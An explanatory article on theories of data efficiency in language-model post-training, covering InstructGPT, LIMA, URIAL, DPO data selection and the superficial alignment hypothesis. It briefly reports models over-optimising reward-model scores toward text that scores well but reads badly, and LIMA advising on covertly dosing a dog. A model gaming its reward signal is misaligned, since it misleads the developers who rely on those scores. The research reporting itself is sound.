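# Why small datasets reshape the behaviour of language models: theories of data efficiency in alignment post-training

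## How a pretrained model becomes an assistant

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. This phase, called pretraining, produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any kind of document, but it makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore add a second phase, post-training, which covers all later training that shapes how the model responds. Post-training uses a tiny fraction as much data as pretraining, but it is enough to turn the base model into a chatbot. Researchers have offered several explanations for why so little data has such a large effect, and not all of them are compatible.

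### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given "The sky is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain around 100,000. A post on the Dwarkesh Podcast blog uses this example to explain one step of training. Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.001%, and the next word in the training text is "blue". The loss for that token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is about 17 bits. It would be 1 bit if the model had given "blue" a probability of one half. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights (the network's internal numbers) to make "blue" more likely after those words. To generate text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

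Nothing in this objective is specific to questions or answers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives this as part of the reason why GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, could produce untruthful or toxic text. When OpenAI prompted GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model wrote four more requests of the same type, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible continuation, since a line like that on a web page may well belong to a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing a pattern, as if the request were text on a random web page.

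A base model can often answer too, if the text before the question makes an answer the likely continuation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried this on GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before users' requests, and the best text they found improved the outputs considerably. Raters still preferred InstructGPT, the post-trained version of GPT-3, 71% of the time over GPT-3 with this added text, compared with 85% of the time over GPT-3 without it.

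GPT-3 is also a purer base model than its successors, because developers now mix instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of pretraining. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately for the open models they built at the Allen Institute for AI.

### Learning from demonstrations

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which each training example pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote such responses, and the SFT set contained about 13,000 prompts. As in pretraining, the model predicts the next token, and its weights are adjusted after the prediction is compared with the actual token. Developers commonly compute the loss only on the response. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), for example, describes leaving the user's side of the conversation out of the loss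 when training the small open model of the same name.

A demonstration provides a fairly rich training signal because the model learns from every token in it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that ordinary text provides very roughly 3 bits of training signal per token. At that rate, a 300-token response provides about 900 bits. The actual amount depends on the model, since a response provides less signal if the base model already assigns it a high probability.

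### Learning from comparisons

Writing good answers is slow, and judging them is quicker. In the second stage of the InstructGPT recipe, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, and each pair is one item of preference data: a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model to these pairs. A reward model is a copy of the language model altered to output a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. For a prompt x with better response y_w and worse response y_l, the loss is

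−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between the two scores means a 50% chance that a contractor prefers the first response, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

Each comparison is a choice between two options, so its label carries at most one bit. In practice it carries less, because InstructGPT's contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, which means one person's choice supplies about 0.15 of a bit about what a colleague would choose. The pairs within a ranking also overlap. Nine responses make 36 pairs, but a full ranking of them carries at most about 18.5 bits, and Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they treated the pairs as separate data points. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. Even if each had come with a full ranking of nine responses, the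 rankings would fit into roughly 76 kilobytes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each training example is now just a prompt. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts in this step, with no new human labels.

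A reward model is an imperfect guide, and a language model that chases its scores too hard drifts towards text that scores well and reads badly. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty, which is a cost on how far the trained model's output distribution moves from that of a reference model, in their case the SFT model. The quantity to maximise becomes

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

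where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. If training raises a response from a probability of 1% to 10%, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 from its score.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. As Hugging Face describes it, DPO treats the change in a response's probability, relative to a frozen reference model, as that response's reward. Training pushes the reward of the better response above that of the worse one, and β again controls how far the model can move from the reference model. The procedure requires no sampling and looks much like supervised fine-tuning with two responses instead of one.

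The one-bit ceiling applies to the label, but when another model wrote the two responses, the texts also carry information. For many of the pairs in Olmo 3, the better response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion, so the label was known before anybody read the texts. Even so, the contrast seems to have mattered more than the good examples. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model further on the better responses alone, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on pairs containing those same responses instead raised the score to 72.9.

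### Learning from checked answers

The newest of the standard stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's responses instead of a reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt and a way to check the response. For Olmo 3's math problems, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0, while for code it runs tests. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

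Reinforcement learning provides the least information per token of text. Responses in the reasoning runs of Olmo 3 averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and a pass-or-fail check on such a response yields at most one bit, which it reaches only when the pass rate is 50%. At a pass rate of 1%, the average falls to about 0.08 bits. When all attempts at a problem pass or all fail, the model has nothing to learn from them, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates a total of 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, for one experiment with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, assuming one bit per attempt.

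Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also drops the KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues report that removing it caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Any theory that relies on the penalty has to account for this result.

### Pass@k, LoRA and checkpoints

Much of the evidence about post-training comes from a few shared tools, including pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%. Comparing pass@1 with pass@10 helps distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that can but seldom does.

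LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a small addition to them. Each weight matrix W becomes W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scale and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the thinnest possible B and A hold 8,192 in total. If such a small addition can match full fine-tuning, the change that post-training makes must be simple in some sense.

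A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Ettinger and colleagues released the intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, so researchers can give a partly pretrained copy the same demonstrations as the finished model and see what the earlier copy lacks.

### The gap in scale

Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage. To make the Instruct version, a general assistant, they then used about 2.6 million examples, made up of 2,152,112 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 259,922 preference pairs and 171,950 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tokens and examples are different units, but for SmolLM3 both figures are available in tokens. Its pretraining used 11.2 trillion and its SFT dataset contains 1.8 billion, a ratio of about 6,000 to 1.

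These figures make post-training look slightly more data-efficient than it is. The Instruct model started from a checkpoint already trained on about 2.27 million reasoning examples, and the count excludes the instruction data mixed into late pretraining. But turning a text predictor into an assistant takes much less data than the figures suggest. About 60% of the Instruct SFT prompts cover mathematics, code, logic and tool use, where developers want to improve the model's skills as well as its behaviour. InstructGPT used 13,000 demonstrations and its 76 kilobytes of rankings, and later work produced a strong instruction-following model from 1,000 examples.

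Fine-tuning had a large effect for the resources it used. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT also generalised to kinds of instructions that were rare in its fine-tuning data. More than 96% of the dataset was in English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. It could also answer questions about code, which was very rare in the data.

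### What the explanations try to explain

Post-training had used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so OpenAI reasoned at the time that it could teach GPT-3 little that was new and mostly "unlocks" what the model could already do. Later accounts refine or dispute this explanation, and they address partly different questions.

Some theories are about what post-training changes. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches the model which format to use with users. On the elicitation account, the base model can already produce a behaviour within a practical number of attempts, and post-training makes that behaviour reliable. On the reweighting account, post-training raises or lowers the probability of responses that the base model already gives. A related line of theory is about coverage, which is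 how much probability the base model gives to good responses, and how much of it pretraining must supply before post-training can work.

Other theories concern how much post-training changes the model. Research on intrinsic dimension finds that fine-tuning needs to move the weights in only a few directions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the change in bits, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a given score on a task. The paper argues that fine-tuning on few examples, training few parameters and writing a good prompt are all ways of finding a short program of this kind.

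The remaining question is why the change spreads to new prompts. According to the persona account, a base model can simulate many characters, and a few examples are enough to select one, whose traits then show up on prompts unlike any in the training set.

Several of these accounts could be true at once. A model might take on a persona because training reweighted its responses, and that reweighting might require changing the weights in only a few directions. Evidence that the change is small therefore does not show what kind of change it is. The accounts do conflict on whether post-training can give a model an ability its base model lacked.

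## How much data is enough, and for what

The number of examples that post-training needs depends on the goal. A few dozen may visibly change a base model's behaviour. The model's score on a task may still be rising after several thousand, and it may keep failing on odd or hostile prompts long after its average score has levelled off. The best-known results about small datasets concern visible change, and much of the dispute over them comes from people reading them as evidence about peak performance or robustness.

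### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the early example. Tens of thousands of prompts were enough for raters to prefer even its smallest version to GPT-3. The training was cheap as well. Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is what a computer doing 10^15 operations a second gets through in a day.)

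A bigger dataset would not necessarily have worked better. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions, with about a million examples from each. The FLAN model beat the model trained on the demonstrations alone in only about 30% of comparisons, and the T0 model did so in about 27%. Academic collections favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

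InstructGPT was not robust, though. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few prompts with false premises. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output, but not without that request. It had learned from the data to follow even harmful instructions, so when the prompt asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

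### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that alignment mostly teaches a format, an idea they called the "superficial alignment hypothesis". If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough. To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, with no preference data or reinforcement learning.

Zhou and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples carefully. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, supplied 400, half on scientific or technical topics and half on other subjects. Another 200 were wikiHow articles, 150 were stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 came from an academic collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the remaining 200 themselves. The prompts were diverse, but the responses all had the tone of a helpful assistant. A Stack Exchange answer, for instance,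 qualified only if it had a score of at least 10, ran to between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and avoided the first person and any mention of other answers. The set totalled about 750,000 tokens. The researchers trained for 15 passes over it and picked a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth, so the model saw each example several times.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of five other systems on 300 test prompts. For each prompt, they picked the better response or said that neither was significantly better. *MetaAI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, later estimated how often LIMA would have won if ties had not been allowed (last column of the table).

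| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither | Other better | LIMA's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

The Alpaca row is the cleanest comparison, because Alpaca 65B started from the same base model as LIMA and trained on 52,000 examples. But other researchers had generated those examples automatically, so the row compares careful curation with bulk generation as much as it compares 1,000 examples with 52,000. LIMA did slightly better than DaVinci003, even though DaVinci003 had gone through RLHF. It clearly lost to the strongest systems of April 2023.

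To separate quantity from quality, Zhou and colleagues ran further experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and had ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples as much as 16-fold did not improve the grade. But with 2,000 examples in each set, a model trained on answers filtered for quality scored about half a point higher than one trained on unfiltered answers. Diversity seemed to matter too, since 2,000 Stack Exchange examples gave significantly better results than 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. This last result is weaker than the others because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the two websites also differ in other ways.

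None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained more than one exchange, and the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges in 6 of 10 live conversations. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues, 10 of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and fine-tuned the base model again. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The sample is small, but the effect is too large to dismiss. The 30 dialogues probably did not teach the model what a conversation is, since its pretraining text must have contained many.

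LIMA did less well on safety. Its training set included 13 examples of fully or partly refusing a harmful request. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into a barking dog's food that would "look natural", LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response.

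### Does the hypothesis follow?

*MetaAI* mainly criticises the evaluation as thin. Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, so their results give little evidence of whether LIMA's facts were right or its code worked. They write in their summary that LIMA's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, but most of those cases were ties. They gave the safety test only to LIMA, so there is no other score to compare its 80% with, and they chose most of the test prompts themselves.

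Readers of the post defended parts of the study. One argued that human judgement is generally a better guide than benchmarks, whose questions can leak into training data, and that GPT-4 was a very demanding comparison. Those are fair points about the experiment, but they do not justify Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the results "strongly" support the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that a small dataset will be enough, but this could also be true for other reasons, for example because pretraining leaves a model able to pick up new skills quickly. And raters' preferences are a poor test of a claim about knowledge and capabilities, since raters can prefer a fluent, well-organised answer that shows little of either.

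The post goes further and argues that the hypothesis is probably false. A few good examples are consistent with a character who behaves well at first and turns harmful later, so fine-tuning on them cannot rule such characters out. One commenter replied that ruling anything out was never part of the hypothesis, which seems right. The argument is a reason to doubt that 1,000 examples make a model robust, but it is little evidence about where the model's knowledge came from.

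### Style settles early and mathematics does not

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) supplied the missing benchmarks in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time, using 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as the dataset held. The tasks were grade-school mathematics (7,500 examples), multi-hop questions, which require combining two facts (2,700), coding (10,000) and instruction following. For instruction following they used Conifer, which has 5,000 prompts with many constraints, and Dolly, which has 15,000 plainer ones.

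Accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples. If P is the accuracy in percent and D is the number of examples, then

P = a · D^(1/b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the formula gives about 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/b), which makes the tasks easy to compare. The table gives the gain from a doubling, relative to the score before it, worked out from the fitted values of b.

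| Task | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| Multi-hop questions | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| Coding | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 3.3% | 4.9% |

The returns diminish quickly, but performance was still improving at 1,000 examples. For Llama 3, more coding examples help about as little as more examples of plain instruction following, while for Llama 2, which is weaker at coding, they help three times as much. How much data is enough therefore depends on the base model as well as the task. Better base models also stayed ahead at every dataset size.

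The power law is best treated as an approximation. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted each curve to a handful of points, and other slowly rising curves might fit equally well. The formula for Llama 3 8B on mathematics also reaches 100% accuracy at around 280,000 examples and then exceeds it, so it must stop holding before that point.

To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of Llama 3 models after 0, 100, 1,000 and all available examples. Formatting errors dropped after 100 examples and then changed little, which agrees with token-by-token comparisons of base and post-trained models, where most differences are stylistic. Reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. The total number of mistakes in mathematics also tracked reasoning errors more closely (r² of 0.98) than formatting errors (0.93), but with so few models that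 difference means little, so the falling error counts are better evidence.

They also trained the same base model, Llama 3 8B, on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of the task being tested. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems, and the version trained on mathematics solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. On multi-hop questions, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model by 57% to 20%, so preference judgements are not always this misleading. But the mathematics result shows that a model can win the kind of preference test Zhou and colleagues used while getting most of the answers wrong.

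Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the claim about knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff and fine-tuned both the base model and a version they had first trained on multi-hop reasoning without any of the new facts. The base model then correctly answered 65% of direct questions about the events and 37% of questions that needed one further step. The version with reasoning training answered 81% and 55%. Fine-tuning can evidently add some facts, but part of the gap between the models must come from something other than the new facts, because the reasoning version already scored 32% and 27% before seeing the events, compared with 8% and 12% for the base model.

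It is less clear that the rising mathematics scores reflect new abilities. Raghavendra and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly, which can rise because the model has learned to do something new or because it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. Reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem can also raise scores on many others, and it is hard to see how one problem could teach that much mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that critics of the hypothesis exploit its undefined terms, such as "capabilities". They propose measuring the length of a program instead.

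### Choosing among preference pairs

Models can also do without much of the data in preference datasets. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on UltraFeedback, a popular set of model responses scored for quality. (The version in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) has 61,135 pairs.) Models trained on a selected 10% of the pairs scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, than models trained on all of them.

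Their explanation is noise. If every label were a coin flip, the best a model could do would be to learn no preference at all, and partly random labels pull it part of the way there. Deng and colleagues therefore keep pairs in which the better response wins by a wide margin. They measure the margin with an external reward model and with a small language model trained on a sample of the data, and convert each margin into a probability that the label is right. For two probabilities p and q, the combined estimate is

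pq / ( pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ).

Two scores of 0.9 combine to about 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.2 combine to only 0.69, so a low score from either source moves a pair down the ranking.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, also beat full-data training, using 50% to 64% of the pairs, with an average win-rate improvement of about 13.6%. They estimated how much each pair would help on a held-out set by checking whether the pair and the held-out set push the weights in the same direction. The middle third of pairs worked best. Pairs with low estimates worsened held-out performance, and pairs with the highest estimates led the model to overfit. They also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another.

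The two methods keep different pairs. Deng and colleagues take those with the widest margins, while Zhang and colleagues find that wide margins under the model being trained tend to go with high estimates, and they distrust the highest estimates. Both methods beat training on the full dataset, which suggests that a lot of it is noisy or redundant and that there may be many good subsets. However, both start from a dataset that somebody has already labelled and then score all of it, so neither result means that developers can collect only a tenth of the data.

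Choosing which pairs to label would save more money, but it seems to be much harder. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random choice with active selection, which picks prompts where the model is uncertain and pairs of responses that the model separates by a wide margin. The study used four models of up to 7 billion parameters and drew new responses from each model as it trained. Active selection gave no consistent advantage in win rate and took about 20 times as long per round. Oh and colleagues suggest that a well-pretrained model's own responses are informative enough for a random sample to work. However, they tested only one active selection method, and it did help when they trained Gemma 2B to be harmless, by avoiding a collapse in general ability that random choice sometimes caused.

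A developer who watches only the win rate can easily mistake this kind of collapse for progress. With a weak judge, some of the models in this study won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting point while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%.

Larger preference sets still help somewhat, but more on some tests than on others. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that DPO on a curated mixture of about 190,000 pairs raised the TruthfulQA score of OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, from 48.6 to 58.2. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. UltraFeedback, with less than a third as many pairs, raised the score to 53.8. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the larger mixture raised the score only from 60.6 to 61.9.

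### The size of current datasets

Developers use millions of examples, even though 1,000 may be enough to make an assistant. Olmo 3 Instruct had over two million prompts for supervised fine-tuning alone, and the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) helps explain why. WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, supplied 302,406 of the prompts, or about 14%. A single dataset on using tools supplied another 227,579, more than 200 times the size of LIMA.

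Other recent models follow the same pattern. The supervised stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model released in March 2026, covers mathematics, science, software engineering and work as an agent, along with dialogue, creative writing and safety. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes packing the examples into sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, three of which would hold all of LIMA. According to *Think Twice* (2026), the open model Metis-1.6 Praxis trained on about 1.02 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of them fine-tuning data. The first fine-tuning stage used 120 billion tokens. During it, the model's score on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 0% to only about 15% by the halfway point, then to 27% by the end. The second stage turned the model into an assistant using 80 billion tokens, over 100,000 times as much text as LIMA. Because that stage also raised the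 model's exam scores, its size doesn't show how much data is needed to teach an assistant's manner.

Post-training has also come to use more computation. Ettinger and colleagues took 56 days to produce the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, including about 9 days of post-training. They then continued its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors. Judging by their schedule, this extension alone used roughly a tenth as much processor time as pretraining, a far larger share than all of InstructGPT's post-training.

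The claim that alignment needs little data therefore holds only in a narrow sense. A good base model can learn to answer questions politely, in a consistent format and over several turns, from perhaps a thousand good examples. Teaching it to solve competition problems, use tools and behave well under pressure takes far more, and developers now call all of this post-training. Even the thousand-example figure may depend partly on earlier training, since a model has less to learn from a small fine-tuning set if it has already seen the format in late pretraining.

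At the largest scale, fine-tuning can supply much of the ability itself. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, point out that developers now post-train on hundreds of billions of tokens, about as many as GPT-3 was pretrained on. They trained randomly initialised models on millions of worked solutions and no other text. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 43% on the 2024 AIME, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached 51% on a competitive programming benchmark. Pretrained models given the same data scored 8 to 20 points higher, so pretraining helped. But the randomly initialised models had no earlier knowledge for fine-tuning to bring out, so a theory built on LIMA's 1,000 examples cannot explain what they learned.

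## Alignment as the choice of a response format

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, small datasets are enough because a model has little left to learn in post-training. In Zhou and colleagues' statement of it, pretraining supplies nearly everything a model knows and can do, and alignment shows the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use in its responses to people. A base model has learned to continue exam papers, adverts, forum arguments and patient answers to beginners' questions, and it spreads its probability over all of them. A subdistribution is one part of that spread, and post-training moves the model to the part where someone helpful is answering a question.

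### Three claims in one

The hypothesis makes one claim about where a model's knowledge comes from and another about what alignment teaches. LIMA mainly tested a consequence of these claims, that a few examples should be enough. Inferring the two claims from that result is the weak step, since a model might also need few examples because it learns quickly. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, similarly criticise later studies for showing that a lightweight method can align a model and then inferring that alignment must be superficial.

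The first two claims are also hard to separate. A model that shows its working step by step often gets more mathematics problems right, so teaching it that format can appear to improve its capability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues add that the usual arguments for the hypothesis are so different that they may not describe a single phenomenon. More direct evidence has to come from comparing what a base model and its post-trained version write.

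### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, made this comparison on 1,000 prompts. They had a post-trained model, such as Llama 2 7B Chat, respond to each prompt by always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the response, they gave the base model the prompt and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the post-trained model chose next. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

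On average, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The remaining 8% or so were shifted, and the share was similarly low for two other pairs of models. Most shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Most factual words were unshifted. In one example, the base model's first choices included the answer, "Chihuahua", and most of the details about the dog's weight and length.

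This is good evidence that the base model already contained the knowledge needed for the answers. It is weaker evidence that the two models differ little, because the base model was always continuing text that the post-trained model had written. After an opening like "The smallest breed of dog is the", few continuations are plausible. A rate of 8% also means about 23 shifted tokens in a 300-token response, and any of them could change the rest of the response. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to chess. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

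### Three examples in a prompt

If a base model lacks only the right manner, a prompt that demonstrates it should be enough. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed text of 1,011 tokens placed before the user's question. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three sample questions with answers. The answers typically restate the question in a friendly way, go through numbered points and end with a short summary. In one, the assistant declines to help someone hurt a friend and offers sympathy and advice instead.

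GPT-4 graded the responses to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each on a scale of 1 to 5. ChatGPT graded the responses to another 200 prompts, designed to provoke harmful output, for safety. The table gives the average of all six grades.

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
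| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples made a large difference. Llama 2 7B scored 3.18 with examples whose answers were plain and brief, and 3.72 with the examples most similar to each question, drawn from a pool of 800,000. It scored higher than both with URIAL's three examples, although they were unrelated to most of the questions. A different set of three worked equally well for Mistral 7B, and Llama 2 70B scored 4.62 with one example. Post-training may also have hidden some knowledge. With URIAL, the Mistral base model correctly answered that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the post-trained version denied it.

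However, language models gave these grades, and a judge biased towards polished responses will favour a method designed to produce them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, cites evidence that surface features of a response can mislead them about its safety. Lin and colleagues compared their judge with people, who agreed with it 87.8% of the time, but surface features can mislead people too.

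How URIAL compares with fine-tuning also depends on the test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports that URIAL does worse than fine-tuning on MT-Bench, an established benchmark for chat models, especially when the base model is more capable. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite, with URIAL doing best on strong base models. Sampling settings, which the later paper found to be crucial, may explain part of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still require fine-tuning.

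### Recovering a post-trained model's answers

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether post-trained models give any information that their base models could not. They used 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended ones, many of them requests for advice. Llama 2 7B Chat's responses to the same question were much more alike than the base model's, but they were also several times longer, and a single one often covered useful points that the base model had spread across several responses. On disputed topics, the chat model usually presented both sides, while the base model usually argued for one. Most of the content that the chat model left out was unhelpful.

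They then tried to get the base model to reproduce the chat model's responses by prompting alone. To compare two responses, they reduced each to its set of distinct word stems, A and B, and calculated

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the share of all the stems that appear in both. On the open-ended questions, two responses from the chat model had an average similarity of 0.34. With the best prompt, the closest of five responses from the base model reached 0.33. On the disputed topics, the figures were 0.36 and 0.31.

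Lake and colleagues go too far in concluding that post-training captures the useful part of what a base model can write and does not extend it. The best prompt included a summary of the answer that the base model had to reproduce, so the test mainly shows that the base model can write up supplied content in the right style. Prompts that showed only the chat model's answers to other questions helped too, but less. The comparison also favours the base model by setting its best of five attempts against an average. Lake and colleagues left out coding and other tasks with narrow solutions, where a missing ability would be easiest to see.

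### Following instructions without training on them

Hewitt and colleagues removed parts of supervised fine-tuning to see which ones mattered. They first trained a model on LIMA's responses with every instruction replaced by an empty string, so it could not learn from this data which response belonged to which instruction. The model still followed instructions, and it won about 43% of comparisons with a model trained on the full instruction-response pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality.

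The base model can already match responses to instructions. Given an instruction, Llama 2 7B assigned a higher probability to the right response than to the response for a random other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the model trained on instruction-response pairs and 50% by chance. The base model fails to answer because both responses are improbable compared with other continuations of the text. Training on responses alone makes all such responses more likely, and the model's existing ranking then favours a suitable one.

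In a second experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained each model on one narrow task. The table shows each model's win rate on general instructions against a model trained on the full LIMA data.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses only | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
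| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

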